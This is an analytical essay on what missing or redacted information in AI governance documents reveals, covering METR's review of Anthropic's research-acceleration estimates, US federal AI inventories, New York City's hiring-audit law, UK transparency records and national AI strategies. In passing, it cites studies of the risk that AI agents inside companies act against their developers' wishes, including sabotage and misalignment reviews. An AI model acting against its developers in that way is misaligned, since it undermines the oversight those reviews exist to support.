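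Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One source was a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

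METR's doubling and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" measure different things. Anthropic estimated how much AI sped up its research, while METR compared the current pace with an earlier one and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI made it about 1.7 times faster (2/1.2). The doubling alone therefore doesn't contradict the August report. The private figures are better evidence that the public wording understated the speed-up.

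Inside access added three kinds of evidence that public text lacked. The first was scores for unreleased models and the dates when most staff could start using them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump with no change in the underlying rate of progress, and that the internal models rule this out. Second, METR could test rival explanations, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Third, METR could ask staff directly. One researcher said that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

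Some of the inside evidence was weak too. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report, finding that the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence about risk, and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

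### Redaction as a form of absence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. Under their agreement, METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

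A marked redaction, like the removals that SB 53 requires developers to describe, at least shows that the missing information exists. It doesn't show whether that information was favourable, since a developer hiding numbers from rivals would remove good and bad results alike. METR had read the evidence, so its published conclusions partly fill the gap, but according to Brinsa it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

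The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, as METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show. METR (2025) judged the redactions in a report on sabotage risk justified on balance and accurately marked. The February 2026 report contained no specific redactions, but METR noted that it relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests and the staff survey. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but removed nothing. The November assessment had far wider access but the most material removed, so a count of redactions would rank Anthropic's most open review as its most secretive.

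Recording how each piece of evidence is missing is more useful.

| What the reader finds | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| No mention of the subject | Perhaps nothing exists, or perhaps the company chose not to discuss it |
| A summary of evidence the company hasn't published | The company claims that evidence exists, and nobody outside may have checked it |
| A marked redaction with a reason | Evidence exists, but its content is unknown |
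| A marked redaction and a reviewer's conclusion | Somebody outside the company has read the evidence and says what it supports |

### How far one company's case goes

METR's work shows that a detailed public report can omit a qualification that changes how readers should interpret it, but not how often this happens. Even if METR had picked Anthropic at random, finding one such omission in a sample of one would give a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the share of developers whose reports have them.

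Anthropic agreed to the review, so it wasn't a random choice. It could decline individual requests for data, and METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. A developer with more to hide would probably have refused the review, so the gap between public and private accounts could be larger elsewhere. The gap could also be smaller at a developer that publishes simpler claims, since Anthropic's wording failed partly because its estimate was so close to a threshold.

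The subject was also narrow. METR examined whether AI was accelerating research, a question for which Anthropic keeps benchmark scores and training records. Checking whether staff follow the company's rules on releasing models would require different evidence, such as approval records and the dates of decisions.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and gave METR some access. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of them withheld anything important to its conclusions. If METR repeated the November assessment at Google, Meta and OpenAI, it could compare each company's public wording with its private estimates and show whether Anthropic's missing qualification was unusual.

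## Government AI documents tested against what agencies and employers did

METR could read Anthropic's files only because Anthropic agreed. Governments can instead legally require an organisation to publish a particular document by a particular date. A researcher can then look for that document rather than search other documents for words.

The absence of a legally required document is usually stronger evidence than a missing word. Suppose a transport ministry publishes an AI strategy that never mentions bias testing, which it had no duty to cover. The same ministry is required by law to publish a list of its AI systems by March, and by November there is no list. To interpret the missing list, a researcher doesn't have to guess which words the ministry might have used, and the ministry can't reply that the subject was outside the document's scope. Unless the researcher overlooked the list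 or the law doesn't apply to the ministry, officials have broken the law. The missing list also suggests that one piece of risk governance is missing, since an organisation needs to know which AI systems it has before it can manage their risks, but the ministry may have a list that it hasn't published.

### Missing plans and inventories at US agencies

A 2019 presidential order told US federal agencies that regulate AI to publish plans setting out their legal powers over it, and the White House budget office set a deadline of May 2021. A second presidential order, in December 2020, told almost all civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their own uses of AI, and official guidance asked for the inventories by March 2022.

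Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) searched for both documents in late 2022 for *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. For each agency, they tried the web address the government had specified, a general web search, the agency's own website and the federal AI website.

The researchers found plans from only 5 of the 41 agencies they thought the 2019 order covered. The Department of Transportation, which regulates cars and aircraft, had not published one. The Department of Energy had, but it had written "None" in every section, so counting documents alone would make it look compliant. The figure of 41 is an estimate because the order didn't name the agencies. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee which ones it covered and got no answer.

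The table shows the results of a search for agencies' AI inventories. An agency counts as having one if its parent department's inventory included the agency's AI uses.

| Agencies covered by the 2020 order | Number | Without an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The first row alone doesn't show that agencies broke the rules. The order didn't specify whether an agency with no AI had to publish an empty inventory, so all 168 might have had nothing to report. To test this, Lawrence and colleagues used an earlier survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. It had looked for machine learning at 142 agencies as of 2019. Of the 49 agencies that the survey linked to AI and the order covered, 23 had no inventory.

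The number of agencies that used AI but had no inventory was probably higher, because the survey was three years old and defined AI more narrowly than the order did. But some of the 23 agencies may have abandoned their systems by 2022 or used only systems that the order exempted, such as national security systems.

The table also shows that a missing inventory was poor evidence that an agency had no AI. About 85% of the agencies not known to use AI had no inventory, compared with 47% of the known users, so the likelihood ratio was only about 1.8. Roughly one in seven of the agencies without an inventory was a known user. For those agencies, the missing inventory was good evidence that they had neglected their duty to report.

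Published inventories had gaps too. Customs and Border Protection had published six privacy assessments and a website about its facial recognition system for travellers, but the system wasn't in its parent department's inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices, although another of its offices had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. The housing department said it had no relevant uses of AI, but the earlier survey had found some. An explicit zero is usually better evidence than a blank, as the research spending figures showed, but this one may have been wrong.

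Lawrence and colleagues first released their findings in December 2022. At least eight agencies, including the housing department, then published an inventory or an explanation. The timing suggests that public criticism prompted some of them to publish, and that some of the earlier failures to publish were due to neglect.

### What later inventories show

Congress has since written the inventory requirement into law. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the number of agencies reporting uses of AI rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. The 2025 inventories listed more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023. Brookings attributes some of the growth to clearer instructions, so not all of it can be counted as new AI. Agencies still decide for themselves what to report, and the inventories leave out AI deployed by the Department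 of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025.

The newer inventories also require agencies to describe their testing, monitoring and appeal process for each "high-impact" use, meaning one where AI is the principal basis for an important decision. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation in 2025 lacked some of this information. These blanks are more informative than a missing paragraph in an annual report, because each agency had to answer a specific question about a specific system. But a blank may mean either that the agency didn't run the test or that it didn't fill in the form.

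This information can also disappear when the definition changes. In 2024 agencies had to flag any AI that significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Brookings matched 207 of the flagged uses to the 2025 inventories and found that agencies had dropped the flag from 32 of them, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Once an agency drops the flag, it no longer has to describe its controls for that use, even if the system works as before.

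### Null compliance in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

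Wright and colleagues don't conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a breach. They give seven possible reasons for not finding a document.

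| Possible reason | Would the employer have broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
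| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Perhaps, since the audit results must be easy to see |

Employers' answers didn't resolve the question. Of the 26 that replied to emails from Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law. In that case, the audit report was missing because the law had changed what the company did.

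The replies also revealed two audit reports that the students had missed. If the employers that didn't reply had unseen reports at the same rate, the students would have missed about 27 more, which is more than the study found in total. The true number is probably lower, because employers with a report had more reason to reply. Even so, a 30-minute search was not enough to show that an employer had no report.

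The federal study could distinguish some breaches from lawful non-disclosure because it had an outside list of agencies that used AI. Wright and colleagues had no such list of employers. Even a list of the software vendors' customers would have solved only part of the problem, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight managers give the score. To find that out, someone would have to watch managers use the score or read their instructions.

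The published reports may also be unrepresentative. An audit calculates an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8.

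Some of those auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This could be rational, since a poor ratio might help someone sue for discrimination, and the claim could cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why. If employers mostly withhold bad results, the missing reports would be worse on average than the published ones, as Milgrom's theory predicts. But outsiders can't count the withheld reports, because they can't tell whether a missing report was withheld or never existed.

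### What the regulator missed

A lack of complaints or penalties may not mean that employers were following New York City's AI hiring law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city department that enforces the law. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an account by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

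The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. At that rate, if five job applicants had called to complain, the department would have had a 24% chance of hearing from none of them (0.75⁵). The few violations on record were therefore weak evidence of good conduct by employers. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools, which could settle many cases of null compliance.

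The city has similar trouble tracking its own AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a separate follow-up audit that found the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and relied on agencies to report them. The city responded that its latest annual list had a record number of tools. That list can still be incomplete, so a tool's absence from it is poor evidence that no agency uses the tool.

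### The UK's transparency records

In November 2021 the UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies explain what an algorithmic tool does, how it works and how it affects decisions. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it.

Records appeared slowly at first. Only two more had appeared in 2024 when the *Guardian* covered the subject that November, according to *How is AI being used in UK government*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector hadn't taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. *Designing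 transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 in spring 2026.

Those totals imply that there were only six records in May 2024. Departments probably didn't start using more than 100 tools in the next two years, so many of the later records must describe tools that were already in use. If, for example, 60 of the 125 tools were in use in May 2024, only 10% of them had a record. A missing record would then have been almost as likely for a tool in use (90%) as for one that didn't exist (100%), and an auditor could have learned almost nothing from it.

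A missing record means more now because the government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records for every tool within the standard's scope that its departments had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* says the government kept this promise. But departments drew up the list of tools, so the promise doesn't cover any tool they failed to identify. The paper compares the records with the government's own list, whereas the federal study in the United States used an outside survey. The paper also excluded the public bodies attached to departments.

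The standard also has deliberate gaps. A member of parliament asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems. In a written answer of February 2026, published as Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister pointed to the transparency records, which cover tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. A program that only summarises officials' meetings would therefore normally need no record. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, departments may also withhold information that could endanger people, hamper law enforcement or help someone cheat the system. The standard is optional for organisations in the wider public sector, so a council without any records has not broken any rule.

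### Do strategies foretell what governments do?

National AI strategies are usually not binding, so they are a harder test of whether text predicts practice. Bendob (2026), in *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries*, compared the strategies of eleven Arab countries with their scores on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which rates 174 countries on digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. Bendob used software to measure how much each strategy discussed subjects matching these four areas, then grouped the countries by emphasis.

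Less prepared countries tended to have more ambitious strategies. Bendob calls this a paradox and suspects that the better-prepared countries are complacent. Many countries that scored poorly on their ability to put ethics into practice also discussed ethics at length in their strategies.

A simpler explanation for the paradox is that a plan mostly covers what its authors still want to do. If 90% of homes in one country have fast internet and 40% in another, the second country's strategy may well have a chapter on broadband, while the first's may not mention it because the problem has largely gone away. An auditor who took that omission for neglect would wrongly rank the first country below the second.

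The comparison can't show which explanation is right. With only eleven countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The IMF also launched its index in 2023, after at least five of the countries had published their strategies between 2018 and 2021, and preparedness in 2023 partly reflects conditions that predate the strategies. A proper test would measure whether countries that promised more improved faster afterwards.

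An index of this kind measures whether a country has the means to use and govern AI, not whether officials do so. The United States has plenty of AI researchers and computing power, yet Lawrence and colleagues found plans from only 5 of 41 agencies. A high score for regulation wouldn't show that a benefits office tests its software before using it. Preparedness scores are a reasonable guide to which governments would struggle to carry out a strategy, but not to whether a government has carried it out.

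Gaps between a strategy's aims and its instruments may be a better warning sign. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compares the aims of 15 to 20 national strategies with the instruments proposed to achieve them, such as funding or regulation. The more coherent strategies backed their economic aims with money for innovation. Ethical aims often had no matching regulation. The vague sample size makes it hard to say how common this was, and the study compares only the texts, so it provides no evidence about implementation. Older laws may also supply the missing regulation. Still, when an aim has no instrument, an auditor can ask a precise question, such as which official enforces the fairness principle and under what law.

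Lawrence and colleagues come closer to testing whether governments do what they write. They listed 45 instructions in the two orders and a 2020 law, the AI in Government Act, and looked for evidence that agencies had followed each one. They could not confirm whether agencies had followed 26 of them (58%). In the two orders, agencies were more likely to have carried out instructions that set a deadline and asked for a specific product. But agencies missed all four deadlines in the Act, and some of the work they completed was 16 months late. Because agencies missed even binding deadlines, a strategy's general promises are weak evidence that they will act.

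### Why strategies are still worth reading

National AI strategies show what a government wants the public to think it cares about. Topic models of these strategies show large differences in how much space countries gave to control and to development. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, studied 22 European strategies and spent six months observing three committees that were drafting AI strategies. They found that the drafters chose their values and emotional language deliberately, with both the public and policymakers in mind. This supports reading a missing subject as a sign of low priority, although three committees are too few to show that all governments work this way.

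Bucher and colleagues also found that people widely use the strategies as reference points in public debates on responsible AI. They didn't measure whether this changes anyone's behaviour. The response to Lawrence and colleagues' findings suggests that it can, since several agencies published the missing material after outsiders pointed out what the order required. A strategy has less force than an order, but campaigners can still quote a minister's promise and ask when it will happen, what the budget is and who is in charge.

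An omission therefore matters even where it reveals little about practice. If a government's strategy makes no promise on job losses, a trade union can't remind ministers of one. If the government runs a retraining scheme that the strategy doesn't mention and later closes it, the union will have no published commitment to cite.
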